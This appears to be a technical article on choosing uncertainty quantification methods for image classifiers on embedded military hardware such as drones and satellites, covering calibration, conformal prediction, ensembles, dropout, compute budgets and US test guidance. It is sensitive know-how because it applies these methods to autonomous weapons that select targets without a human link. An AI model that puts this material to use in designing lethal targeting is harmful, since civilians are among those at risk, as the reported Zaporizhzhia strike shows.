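# Choosing uncertainty quantification methods for classifiers on embedded military hardware

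## What a fielded classifier should report, and what its hardware allows

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that estimates how far to trust a model's individual answers. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as types of vehicle. Most image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. Armed forces put such networks on drones, missiles, satellites and ground sensors, where they run on embedded hardware, a small computer inside the device that shares its power supply. A plain classifier gives a class and a score. Whoever acts on the answer also needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, in order to decide whether to act or pass the image to a person.

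Measuring uncertainty takes computation, and embedded hardware has little to spare. The available methods differ considerably in how much they need, and at least as much in the assurance they provide. Some produce a number that tends to rise when the model is wrong. Others guarantee an error bound under stated assumptions, and a tester can confirm or refute that guarantee with a finite amount of data. In war, the assumptions deserve as much attention as the bound, because an opponent has every reason to break them.

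An invented example illustrates the trade-offs. A drone sorts colour image crops of 224 by 224 pixels into 8 vehicle classes, including tank, fuel truck and bus. One forward pass (a single run of the network on one input) takes 12 ms at 15 W, or 0.18 J. All processing of a camera frame must finish within 33 ms. The developers have 1,000 labelled images held out of training, and they want the drone's answer to include the true class 90% of the time. The timing is realistic. In NVIDIA's benchmarks, ViT-Base, a widely used network for images of this size, ran at 98 images per second on the 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano module in its original settings, or about 10 ms per image.

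### From pixels to softmax scores

The network's input is 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. The backbone, which is every layer except the last, turns them into a much shorter list of features, numbers that reflect whatever shapes and textures helped to separate the classes in training. For each class the last layer then computes a weighted sum of the features. The results are 8 raw scores called logits, z₁ to z₈, which can be of any size and either sign. Finally the softmax function converts them into scores between 0 and 1:

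pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₈))

Suppose the logits are 5 for tank, 2 for fuel truck and 0 for each of the other six classes. The exponentials are 148.4 for tank, 7.4 for fuel truck and 1 for each of the other six, which add up to 161.8. Tank gets a softmax score of 0.92, fuel truck gets 0.05, and the other six classes together get a little under 0.04.

Because the scores sum to 1, people often read them as probabilities. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis on running networks on small devices, Klein (2025) calls them uncalibrated scores with no basis in probability theory. The formula supports this, since doubling every logit in the example raises the score for tank from 0.92 to 0.997 even though the ranking and the evidence in the image are unchanged. Ordinary training also pushes logits up, because even after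 a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, larger logits still reduce the training error that the procedure minimises.

A more serious problem for a drone over a battlefield is that the softmax has no entry for "none of these". A combine harvester, for example, is not among the 8 classes and appeared in no training image, but its scores must still sum to 1. If its long unloading pipe produces features like those of a gun barrel, the logit for tank may be well above the rest, and the drone reports a tank at 0.92. This number shows only that the features favour tank over the other seven classes, and does not measure whether the image crop resembles anything in the training data. Klein notes that networks often give highly confident wrong answers on such inputs.

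Miscalibration on familiar inputs is probably less severe than its reputation suggests. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out that modern networks are often better calibrated than the older ones that prompted much of the concern. Developers can also correct confidence with almost no extra computation by using temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number fitted on held-out images. The ranking of the classes, and so the accuracy, stays the same. With a temperature of 2, the 0.92 in the example falls to 0.58, but it does so for both the harvester and any real tank with the same logits, so the correction cannot tell the two apart. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly warn that a model with well-corrected confidence can still be confidently wrong once conditions change.

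### Terms for doubt, and for guarantees

A classifier's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often its labels are right. If the drone labels 500 crops with 80% confidence, about 400 of those labels should be right. Calibration is a property of a group of labels, so nobody can check it on a single crop.

Researchers divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, and more training data would not remove it. A truck seen through dust at long range, for instance, may cover too few clear pixels to show its type. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it, as when a network trained only on summer images is given an image of a tank in white winter paint. The main practical reason to separate the two is that they have different remedies, such as flying closer in the first case and collecting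 winter images in the second. Gillis and Trappenberg call the usual mathematical split a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and the features it uses. For example, the truck in the dust might be easy to classify with a thermal camera.

The winter tank is also an example of distribution shift, which is any change in the mix or appearance of inputs and labels between calibration and use. When a drone moves from a supply road full of trucks to a sector full of tanks, the change in mix is a shift even if every vehicle looks exactly as it did in the training images.

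The remaining terms concern guarantees. A prediction set is the list of labels that a conformal method cannot rule out for an input. Conformal methods are the only family here built around such sets. For the truck in the dust, the set might be "fuel truck or bus" rather than a single label. Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true label. Target coverage is written 1 − α, so the drone's 90% target means α = 0.1, and about 1,800 of the sets for 2,000 crops should contain the right class. The method derives its threshold for including a label from the calibration set, which here is the 1,000 held-out images.

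A system that always lists all 8 classes has perfect coverage but is useless, so the size of the sets matters as much as the coverage percentage. Coverage is also an average over all inputs. If fuel trucks make up 5% of the crops, the sets could omit the correct label for half of them while overall coverage stays at 90%, as long as coverage for the other classes averages about 92%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the condition that reordering the calibration and test examples would leave their joint probability unchanged. In practice, if the drone's 1,000 calibration images were shuffled together with tomorrow's crops, it should be impossible to tell from the images which set each came from. Calibrating in July and flying in January breaks this condition, because snow appears only in the January images. An enemy can also break it deliberately by setting out decoys or repainting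 vehicles.

### What the hardware allows

Microcontrollers, the smallest hardware option, are single chips that combine a processor with its memory. They suit ground sensors that must run for a long time on a battery. A typical line from STMicroelectronics, which includes the STM32F765, runs at up to 216 MHz with 512 KB of working memory and up to 2 MB of flash for the program and the weights. At one byte per number, one crop from the drone example would fill more than a quarter of the working memory before the first layer produced any output. ViT-Base has roughly 86 million weights, about forty times what the flash could hold at one byte each. Such a chip needs a far smaller network, and usually smaller images too. Newer chips relax these limits but do not remove them. The STM32N6 has 4.2 MB of working memory and an accelerator for neural networks that performs up to 600 billion operations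 per second, according to STMicroelectronics' *Achieve new performance levels in industrial and consumer applications with STM32N6*.

The middle class consists of modules with a graphics processor. Among these, NVIDIA's Jetson family appears most often in recent reports of onboard recognition. NVIDIA gives these memory sizes and power settings for the Orin generation; the last row is the larger Thor series.

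| Module | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 4–8 GB | 7–25 W |
| Jetson Orin NX | 8–16 GB | 10–40 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 32–64 GB | 15–60 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin Industrial | 64 GB | 15–75 W |
| Jetson Thor | up to 128 GB | 40–130 W |

The drone in the example could carry an 8 GB Orin Nano running at its 15 W setting. The main constraints would then be time and energy rather than memory, which should be enough even for several copies of the network.

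On satellites, radiation also corrupts memory and damages ordinary chips. AMD's *XQR Versal for Space 2.0 Applications* describes a radiation-tolerant processor that operators can reconfigure without limit in orbit, so they could install a better uncertainty method years after launch. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Alpha Data Releases ADM-VB630* gives a power budget of 4 to 25 W for a reference board built around a chip of this type, which is similar to that of a small Jetson. AMD's *Available for Order* notes that a satellite that detects cloud need not transmit pictures of it, so onboard classification can also save power.

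Some operators fly commercial modules instead. On 25 March 2026, Pelican-4, a satellite operated by the imaging company Planet, photographed the airport at Alice Springs, Australia, and an onboard Jetson Orin detected the aeroplanes in the image (Via Satellite, 2026). Planet (2026) reported a detection accuracy of 80% on raw imagery. That is respectable for a first attempt, but a user on the ground needs to identify the wrong detections, and an average accuracy doesn't help with that.

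On any platform, the specification sheet overstates what can run in the field, partly because of heat. In the uncapped mode of the Orin Nano and NX, NVIDIA's software lowers the clock rate when the module exceeds its thermal budget, which makes every pass slower. A method that meets its deadline on a cool test bench may therefore miss it in a hot, sealed airframe. NVIDIA's benchmarks give an idea of the size of the effect. On the 8 GB Orin Nano, ViT-Base processed 98 images per second in the original mode and 158 in a later, faster one, or about 10 ms and 6 ms per pass.

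The battery is another constraint. On an electric drone it also drives the propellers, so every extra forward pass shortens the flight a little, and a heavier battery or heat sink leaves less weight for the payload. The Russian V2U strike drone, which carries a Jetson Orin, can lift at most 3.5 kg. Power is even more limited on a ground sensor that has to sit unattended for months. Such a sensor can't run a Jetson continuously, because a steady 15 W uses 360 Wh a day, equivalent to several laptop batteries.

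The frame rate also rules out running heavier models on board for every frame, though they might give a useful second prediction. Grounding DINO, a larger network that finds objects from a text description, runs at 4.1 images per second on the 8 GB Orin Nano in its original mode, so seven of the example drone's frames would go by during one pass.

These limits do not apply on the ground, so where a radio link holds, it may be sensible to send the video down. Ukraine's Avengers platform, part of the country's DELTA digital system, analyses video streams from drones. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* repeats defence ministry figures from 2025 that Avengers identified about 70% of enemy equipment and took 2.2 seconds to detect an object. That is more than sixty times the example drone's allowance per frame, but the delay matters little if an analyst is watching.

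Jamming removes this option, and some weapons now operate without the link. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) separates systems that home in on a target an operator has picked from systems that pick the target themselves. Its example of the second kind is a Molniya drone with a Jetson Orin that attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators had sent it to the station, and near the end of the flight the software selected an object there, probably propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, killing three people.

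The account comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists who spoke to *The New York Times*. They are on one side of the war, but their evidence is fairly specific. NVIDIA recognised its module in photographs, and the unencrypted memory held code listing the categories of object that the system had learned to attack. That is much stronger evidence than a chip alone. When Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported a Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monochrome missile, it concluded only that the missile may use AI. A better measure of confidence might not have changed the outcome in Zaporizhzhia, where the fatal error seems to have been in navigation. The case is still relevant because The Insider reports that wreckage of such drones had no antennas for remote control. Without a link to an operator, a classifier cannot refer a doubtful image to a person, so any rule for handling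 doubt has to be on board before take-off.

### Five families of methods

Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starting points, average their scores and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times, switches off a different random part each time, and measures how much the answers vary. Bayesian neural networks replace fixed weights with probability distributions and average the predictions over many draws, though some versions reduce computation by doing this only for the last layer. Evidential networks produce, in one pass, a distribution over possible class probabilities, which should be wide when there is little evidence. Conformal prediction uses the calibration set to turn a network's scores into prediction sets without changing the network.

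The first three, in their standard forms, need several passes per image, and Klein identifies repeated sampling as the main difficulty for Bayesian networks on embedded devices. Only conformal prediction guarantees coverage with a finite calibration set and any underlying network, provided the data are exchangeable. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that it also works on top of the other four, so a designer can use the available computing power to produce better scores and still apply conformal prediction at the end.

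## Setting the compute budget and deciding what guarantee is wanted

Choosing a method starts with writing down how much computation each answer may use and what guarantee the answers must meet. It makes sense to set the compute budget first, because it can rule out several methods before anyone trains a network. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise advises comparing a model's expected power, cooling and computing needs with the platform's limits before developers settle on a design.

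### The compute budget

The budget covers latency, which is the time from image to answer, and the battery energy used for each answer. It also covers the working memory that holds the image and intermediate results while the network runs, and the permanent storage taken up by the network's weights.

For the invented drone, a forward pass takes 12 ms and each frame allows 33 ms. Two passes take 24 ms and a third would bring the total to 36 ms, so the limit is two. The remaining 9 ms has to cover everything else, including finding the vehicles and cutting out the crops. Multiplying out the standard forms of the main methods gives these figures for one crop:

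| Method | Passes | Time | Energy | Copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 1 | 12 ms | 0.18 J | 1 |
| Plain classifier with a conformal threshold | 1 | 12 ms | 0.18 J | 1 |
| Evidential network | 1 | 12 ms | 0.18 J | 1 |
| Ensemble of five, run in turn | 5 | 60 ms | 0.9 J | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 30 | 360 ms | 5.4 J | 1 |

The conformal row is the same as the plain one because the only extra work is comparing eight scores with a stored number, which takes negligible time.

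The limit of two passes applies to the whole frame. With three vehicles in view, even the plain classifier needs 36 ms if it processes the crops one at a time. The budget should therefore state the largest number of crops per frame the drone must handle. It should also use the pass time of a hot module, because two passes no longer fit once heat slows each one from 12 to 17 ms.

However, the 33 ms budget can be changed. A vehicle usually stays in view for many frames, so if the mission needs only ten answers a second, the drone can classify every third frame and spend up to 99 ms on each. That is enough time for eight passes, which makes an ensemble of five possible. Thirty dropout passes would still take nearly four times as long as that budget allows.

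Energy matters less than time on this drone. One pass per frame averages about 5.5 W, or 2.7 Wh over a half-hour flight, and a second pass doubles both. Running an ensemble of five on every frame would need 27 W, which exceeds the module's 15 W setting, but the ensemble would already miss the deadline. For a ground sensor, energy may matter more than time. If its processor starts fifty times a day and a half-second delay is acceptable, running 30 passes each time would use 270 J a day, less than 0.1 Wh. Starting the processor might well use more energy than the passes.

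Memory limits depend even more on the platform. A network with 86 million weights takes up 172 MB at two bytes per weight, so an ensemble of five needs 860 MB, which an 8 GB module can hold. On a microcontroller with 2 MB of flash, each of the five networks could use at most 400 KB, before counting the program. Five networks that small may be less accurate together than one larger network, because shrinking them may lose more accuracy than averaging their outputs gains.

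Developers often shrink a network to fit the device, for instance by storing each weight in one byte instead of four. This changes the network's scores. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires testers to consider the effects of such compression or conversion. A temperature or conformal threshold fitted to the original network may be wrong for the compressed one, so developers should fit it to the version they will deploy.

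### When several passes cost less than their sum

The table assumes that passes run one after another. A graphics processor can also process several inputs together as a batch, which often takes less time than separate passes. One reason is that the processor has to fetch every layer's weights from memory, and with a batch it can fetch them once for all the inputs. Another is that a single small image may leave many of the processor's arithmetic units idle.

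A rough model splits the time for a batch of n inputs into a fixed part a and a part b that grows with each input:

T(n) = a + b × n

If the drone's 12 ms consists of a = 7 ms and b = 5 ms, four batched passes take 27 ms, so the frame has room for four passes rather than two. Batching cuts thirty passes from 360 ms to 157 ms, which is still far too slow. If one image already keeps the processor fully busy, a is close to zero and batching saves almost no time. Only a measurement on the actual module can show which case applies, and a later section reports such measurements.

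Dropout suits batching because every pass uses the same stored weights, so the developer can put 30 copies of the crop in one batch. If dropout acts only in the last few layers, the device can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the last few. Ensemble members have different weights, so the processor must fetch five sets whatever the batch size. The processor can still save time by running members in parallel if it has idle units, or by giving each member all the crops from a frame at once.

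Batching also uses more working memory, since intermediate results for all the inputs must be stored at the same time. Three copies of the drone's crop would nearly fill a microcontroller's 512 KB. Batching can make published speeds misleading too. A figure of 100 images per second might mean one answer every 10 ms or a batch of eight every 80 ms, and only the first would meet the drone's deadline.

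### Four kinds of guarantee

Suppliers use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. The strongest is a theorem that holds for the number of examples available, under assumptions the supplier can write down. The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction is of this kind, and it assumes exchangeability. The drone's 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn, so the threshold on one drone may give 89% or 91%.

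A tester can also bound the error rate directly by running the finished system on fresh labelled images and counting its errors. Suppose the drone carries an ensemble and names a vehicle only when the averaged softmax score exceeds 0.95. The tester collects 300 images on which the drone names a vehicle, and finds that all 300 labels are right. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be smaller at any higher error rate. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the labels the drone gives are wrong. A larger test would allow for a few errors, and the section on acceptance testing gives the sample sizes.

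This calculation works equally well for ensembles, dropout, an evidential network or a plain softmax score, so conformal prediction is not the only way to get a checkable guarantee. The test assumes that the images are independent draws from the conditions of use. Video frames of the same parked truck are not independent, so 300 of them are closer to one observation than to 300. The developers must also set the rule before they see the results.

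Conformal prediction adds a way to set the threshold so that the system meets its target, whereas a test only measures the system as it stands. If the bound comes out at 4% when the requirement is 1%, the developers have to raise the threshold and test again on new images, because they used the old ones to choose it. The conformal procedure finds a threshold for 90% coverage from the calibration images in one step. A weak network then produces larger prediction sets, perhaps with five labels where a good network would give one.

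A tester can also examine several cut-offs on the same images by demanding stronger evidence for each. To keep the total chance of a wrong pass at 5% across 20 cut-offs, each may have only a 0.25% chance. An error-free run would then need to be about 600 images long instead of 300. The longer test may be reasonable for a programme that already has an ensemble it trusts and wants single labels instead of sets.

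Bayesian methods support a weaker claim, that their probabilities are calibrated on average if the prior and the model of the data are correct and the computation is exact. The prior is a probability distribution over the weights, chosen before training and then updated with the training data. Nobody has good grounds for believing a particular prior over 86 million weights, though, and on a small device the computation is always approximate. Evidential networks have a similar difficulty, because their outputs measure evidence correctly only if the networks learned to do so in training.

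Conformal prediction also depends on an assumption, exchangeability, but this concerns how the images were collected. A programme can help make it hold, for example by drawing calibration images at random from the same flights as the test images, whereas it cannot make a Bayesian prior true. A Bayesian network may still produce excellent uncertainty estimates, and a test on fresh data can show that they are good enough, but the assurance then comes from the test rather than from Bayes' theorem.

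A good benchmark record is the weakest claim. If ensembles have done well on many public image datasets, it is sensible to shortlist one, but that record gives no bound for this camera, these 8 classes or this theatre of war. A tester also couldn't refute the claim, because the benchmark results would still be true even if the drone mislabelled half of the objects it imaged.

Whichever guarantee a programme chooses, the requirement should also specify how useful the answers must be. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a hypothetical example of a chemical agent detector whose developers earn rewards only for detecting attacks. Training then raises the false alarm rate, possibly until the detector is useless. A contract that rewarded only coverage would have the same flaw, because it would not limit the size of the prediction sets. For the drone, a better requirement might be that, on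 crops from this camera in the stated area and season, at least 90% of prediction sets contain the true class and the average set has no more than two labels.

### What US test guidance asks for

Neither the manual nor the guidebook requires a classifier to report calibrated confidence or a prediction set. Under the Department of Defense manual, programmes must include metrics such as accuracy, precision (the share of positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases the model finds), and must explain how they will derive further metrics to suit the mission. A programme can therefore choose to add coverage or calibration. The manual also says testers should look for "confidence" between the user and the system, which is closer to trust than to a number attached to a label.

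The Department of Defense guidebook gives the same basic metrics for classifiers, plus a score that combines precision and recall, but no measure of calibration. It comes closest to the subject in a table of recommended tests for human users, which advises testers to compare the accuracy and uncertainty of the information with what warfighters need. It also discusses at length calibrated trust, which means that people rely on a system as much as its performance deserves. Calibrated trust differs from calibrated confidence, but it is hard to see how an operator could achieve it with a drone that reports every label the same way, regardless of confidence.

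The guidebook's advice on runtime assurance is more demanding in practice. A monitor checks whether the network is dependable on each input and switches to a simpler, safer alternative if it is not. Testers have to verify that the monitor can distinguish these cases in real time and that the whole system works within the available power and cooling. An uncertainty score could serve as the monitor, and testers would then count how many wrong labels it flags and how many correct ones it rejects. One check the guidebook suggests is whether the output changes when the input changes very slightly. This would take at least one more pass through the network, which would use up the drone's compute budget.

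The manual requires testers to keep an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see, so the drone's 1,000 calibration images cannot double as the acceptance test. The set must also include examples unlike the training data. Suppose it holds 800 ordinary images, on which coverage is 90%, and 200 unfamiliar ones, on which coverage is 60%. Overall coverage is then 84%. This would not contradict the conformal theorem, whose guarantee does not extend to the unfamiliar images, but a commander would want to know about the 60%, so testers should report coverage for the two groups separately.

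Both documents also cover more than average performance. Under the Department of Defense manual, live fire testing (tests of survivability and lethality) must include evasion, where an opponent tries to deceive the system, and data poisoning, where someone corrupts its training data. Testers must also make it possible to detect drift in the data promptly. In the guidebook, the Department lists adversary responses as one cause of such drift and asks testers to measure average and worst-case behaviour separately. Measuring coverage on a test range with no adversary is therefore only part of the testing described in these documents.

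The two texts differ in authority, because manuals set out what programmes must do and guidebooks explain how to do it (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*). The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. In June 2025, Jordan and Sparrow, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, listed it among current policy and announced plans for a second edition of the guidebook. Either text may have changed since, so a programme should confirm the current version before copying requirements into a contract.

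DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, last issued in January 2023, adds obligations if the drone can select and attack targets without further human action. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, reviewers must confirm before formal development that such a weapon will either complete an engagement within the time the commander intended, obtain further orders or break off. A drone without a radio link cannot obtain orders, but it could follow a rule such as "break off unless the set contains only one label", which a tester could check.

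Whether these obligations apply depends on how the directive defines an autonomous weapon, which was still in dispute in July 2026. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. Any likely wording should exclude a drone that only sorts images for an analyst, but it may cover one that passes its labels straight to a guidance system. Developers of the latter should check the text in force before they set the requirement.

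## Averaging several passes: deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian networks

Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and sampled Bayesian networks compare the scores of several versions of a network on the same crop, to check whether another network, trained equally well on the same images, would have given a different answer. A plain classifier cannot show this because it gives the same scores every time it runs on a crop. The three methods differ in how they produce the versions.

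### Where the versions come from

For a deep ensemble, the developers train M networks of the same design on the same images. Each starts from different random weights and gets the images in a different random order. At run time the device puts the crop through all M networks and averages their scores for each class y:

p(y) = (1/M) × [p₁(y) + p₂(y) + … + p_M(y)]

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended an ensemble of five networks. They got worse results when they trained each network on its own random resample of the training data, a common way to make ensemble members differ, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images. Random initial weights and data ordering made the networks differ enough without resampling, and the usual classifier training procedure needs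 no other change.

Suppose the five members of an ensemble give the combine harvester scores of 0.92, 0.90, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20 for "tank". The average is 0.59, while a real tank might get about 0.9 from all five. Temperature scaling, by contrast, cannot separate the harvester from the real tank.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of the network's units (its intermediate values) to zero at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. With Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, so each of T passes uses a different random mask, and they average the results:

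p(y) ≈ (1/T) × [p(y | mask₁) + … + p(y | mask_T)]

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) provides the theoretical case for Monte Carlo dropout. It proves that a network with dropout before every layer of weights is equivalent to an approximation of a known Bayesian model, the deep Gaussian process. The proof does not cover the many image networks that have dropout in only one or two places.

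In a Bayesian neural network, the training images turn the prior into a posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the data. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. The most common substitute, variational inference, learns a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of stored values. At run time the device draws T complete sets of weights from these distributions and averages over them:

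p(y) ≈ (1/T) × [p(y | weights₁) + … + p(y | weights_T)]

Both sampling methods add some noise. If the tank score varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 30 passes has a standard error of about 0.04. The example drone can run only two passes one after another in a frame, which gives a standard error of about 0.14. An ensemble doesn't add this noise because its members are fixed.

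### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how widely a set of scores is spread over the classes:

H(p) = −[p(1) ln p(1) + p(2) ln p(2) + …]

It is zero when one class has the whole score and highest when all classes tie, at 0.693 for two classes and 2.08 for eight. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + mutual information

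The average entropy is high when the individual members are themselves undecided, so people use it as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is high when the members disagree, and serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much one would learn about the label by finding out which member's weights are the right ones. Two-class cases show the difference:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
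|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same averaged scores, so an operator who saw only those scores could not tell the two cases apart. In the first row, the two members assign fairly high probability to different classes, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the object. In the second, neither member strongly favors one class, which suggests that the image is ambiguous and that flying closer may help.

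The third row shows the main weakness of mutual information. If both members learned the same misleading shortcut and mistake the harvester for a tank with a score of 0.9, they agree, so the mutual information is zero, as it would be for a real tank.

The aleatoric estimate can also include some uncertainty that comes from unfamiliar inputs. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) used the matching split for numerical predictions, which divides variance instead of entropy, and tested networks on California housing data with values outside the training range. A single network provides no disagreement between members to measure, so the whole increase in its uncertainty counted as aleatoric, and that estimate rose from 0.011 to 0.044. At least part of the rise probably came from the inputs being unfamiliar.

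### Why dropout and variational methods understate epistemic uncertainty

A large network can fit its training images in many ways. One set of weights might recognise tanks mainly by the outline of the turret and another by the texture of the tracks. Both would work on the training set, but they could classify a harvester differently. The weight settings between two such solutions fit the images badly, so training that starts near one rarely ends at the other. Separate random starts therefore tend to reach separate solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg credit this explanation of why ensembles work to Fort and colleagues in 2020.

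Variational inference usually covers only one group of solutions. Training penalises the learned distribution heavily for including weights that are unlikely under the true posterior, but only lightly for leaving out likely ones, so a simple bell-shaped distribution fits around a single solution. Networks sampled from it are similar and tend to make the same mistakes. Dropout has a similar limitation, because every masked network is the same trained network with some units switched off.

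A second problem with dropout is that the developers choose the dropout rate, the share of units to remove, and this rate sets the size of the reported uncertainty as well as the strength of the training technique. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pointed out that a sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data. With a fixed dropout rate, training on ten times as many tank images won't necessarily reduce the spread between passes, even though it should.

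In Klein's test on points scattered around a sine curve, dropout's estimate of epistemic uncertainty mostly did not rise outside the range of the training data, while an ensemble of about ten networks gave stable estimates. On the familiar part of the housing data, dropout's epistemic variance was higher than a deep ensemble's (0.013 against 0.001), but on the unfamiliar part it was lower (0.176 against 0.386). A drone using dropout might therefore flag too many ordinary trucks and still respond too weakly to a new vehicle.

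### How the methods compare in tests

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison under distribution shift, and it tested Bayesian and other methods on classification problems. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, in both this benchmark and a 2020 comparison by Gustafsson and colleagues, deep ensembles outperformed approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg add that, in later work, the lead of ensembles narrows once each single network is properly calibrated, and methods that need less computation can recover much of the benefit.

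A recent small-scale test gave broadly similar results. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained the same network design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in 10 classes, and repeated each experiment five times. They tested on clean images, heavily corrupted images, and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column gives the chance that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar image. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

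| Method | Accuracy, clean | Calibration error, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted | Separation of house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4% | 55.8% | 32.3% | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 2.1% | 57.8% | 25.1% | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7% | 57.5% | 20.6% | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2% | 54.7% | 30.8% | 0.888 |

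The ensemble did best on most measures, but its confidence on corrupted images was still off by about 21 percentage points on average, which is poor calibration for a sensor that will be used in dust and rain.

The gain can be modest on larger networks. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, combined three copies of ViT-Base on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.2%. When the images with the least certain predictions were declined to keep errors at 5%, the single network classified 64.2% of all images and the ensemble 67.6%. Three times the computation is a lot for that gain on a drone, though it may be acceptable on a ground station. The ensemble's calibration error was about three times the single network's until temperature scaling corrected it. The error was probably higher because averaging lowered the confidence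 of members that were already well calibrated, while making the combined answers more accurate.

Dropout has done less well in recent work on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) added several methods to a large pretrained network, including dropout and an ensemble of ten decoders (the final part of the network) on a shared backbone. They measured the share of wrongly labelled pixels whose uncertainty was above the image's median. On ordinary street scenes, this was 76% for the plain network, 80% for dropout and 92% for the ensemble. In synthetic rain it was 81%, 78% and 83% respectively, and on indoor scenes the plain network came first. They used only the dropout layers already in the design, which may have weakened that method. They concluded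 that no single method is best everywhere.

### Cheaper ways to get several answers

BatchEnsemble saves memory by sharing one weight matrix W per layer among all the members. Each member m has two short lists of numbers, r and s, and multiplies the weight in row i and column j by rᵢ × sⱼ:

W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ)

Here ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights plus 2,000 numbers per member, so five members need 1.01 million numbers instead of 5 million. The device can process all members as one batch, but it still has to do the arithmetic for each member.

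The members of a BatchEnsemble may hardly differ. In the test above, their disagreement on corrupted images was 0.008, against 0.176 for the deep ensemble. Zamyatin and colleagues also trained four-member BatchEnsembles on handwritten digits and found the members nearly identical in both their weights and their predictions. Blørstad and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on tabular and time-series data with far fewer weights, but its epistemic variance on unfamiliar housing data was 0.073, much lower than the ensemble's 0.386. The original BatchEnsemble work also reported stronger results on images, with larger networks and longer training. The image results are more relevant to the drone, and its developers should at least measure how often members disagree before relying on them.

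Packed-Ensembles combine several narrower networks in one. They divide each layer's channels (its parallel feature maps) into groups and remove the connections between groups, so each group works as a separate member. Halving a network's width leaves about a quarter of its weights, so four half-width members need roughly as much memory as one full network. Members can differ more than in BatchEnsemble because they share no weights, but each is smaller and may be less accurate. Lafage and colleagues found that on driving scenes, a packed ensemble with a quarter of a deep ensemble's weights slightly outperformed the single network at 5% error. They also found that on ImageNet, a packed ensemble did worse than the single network, answering 62.0% of images at that error rate.

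A Tiny-Deep Ensemble duplicates even less, because its members share everything except their normalization layers (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024, *Tiny Deep Ensemble*). Modern networks use these layers to rescale intermediate values to a standard range and then apply a learned multiplier and offset. Developers can train one network, freeze its weights, and then retrain only the normalization layers once per member. At run time, simple hardware runs the members one after another, while a graphics processor can run them together on a batch of copies of the input. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed.

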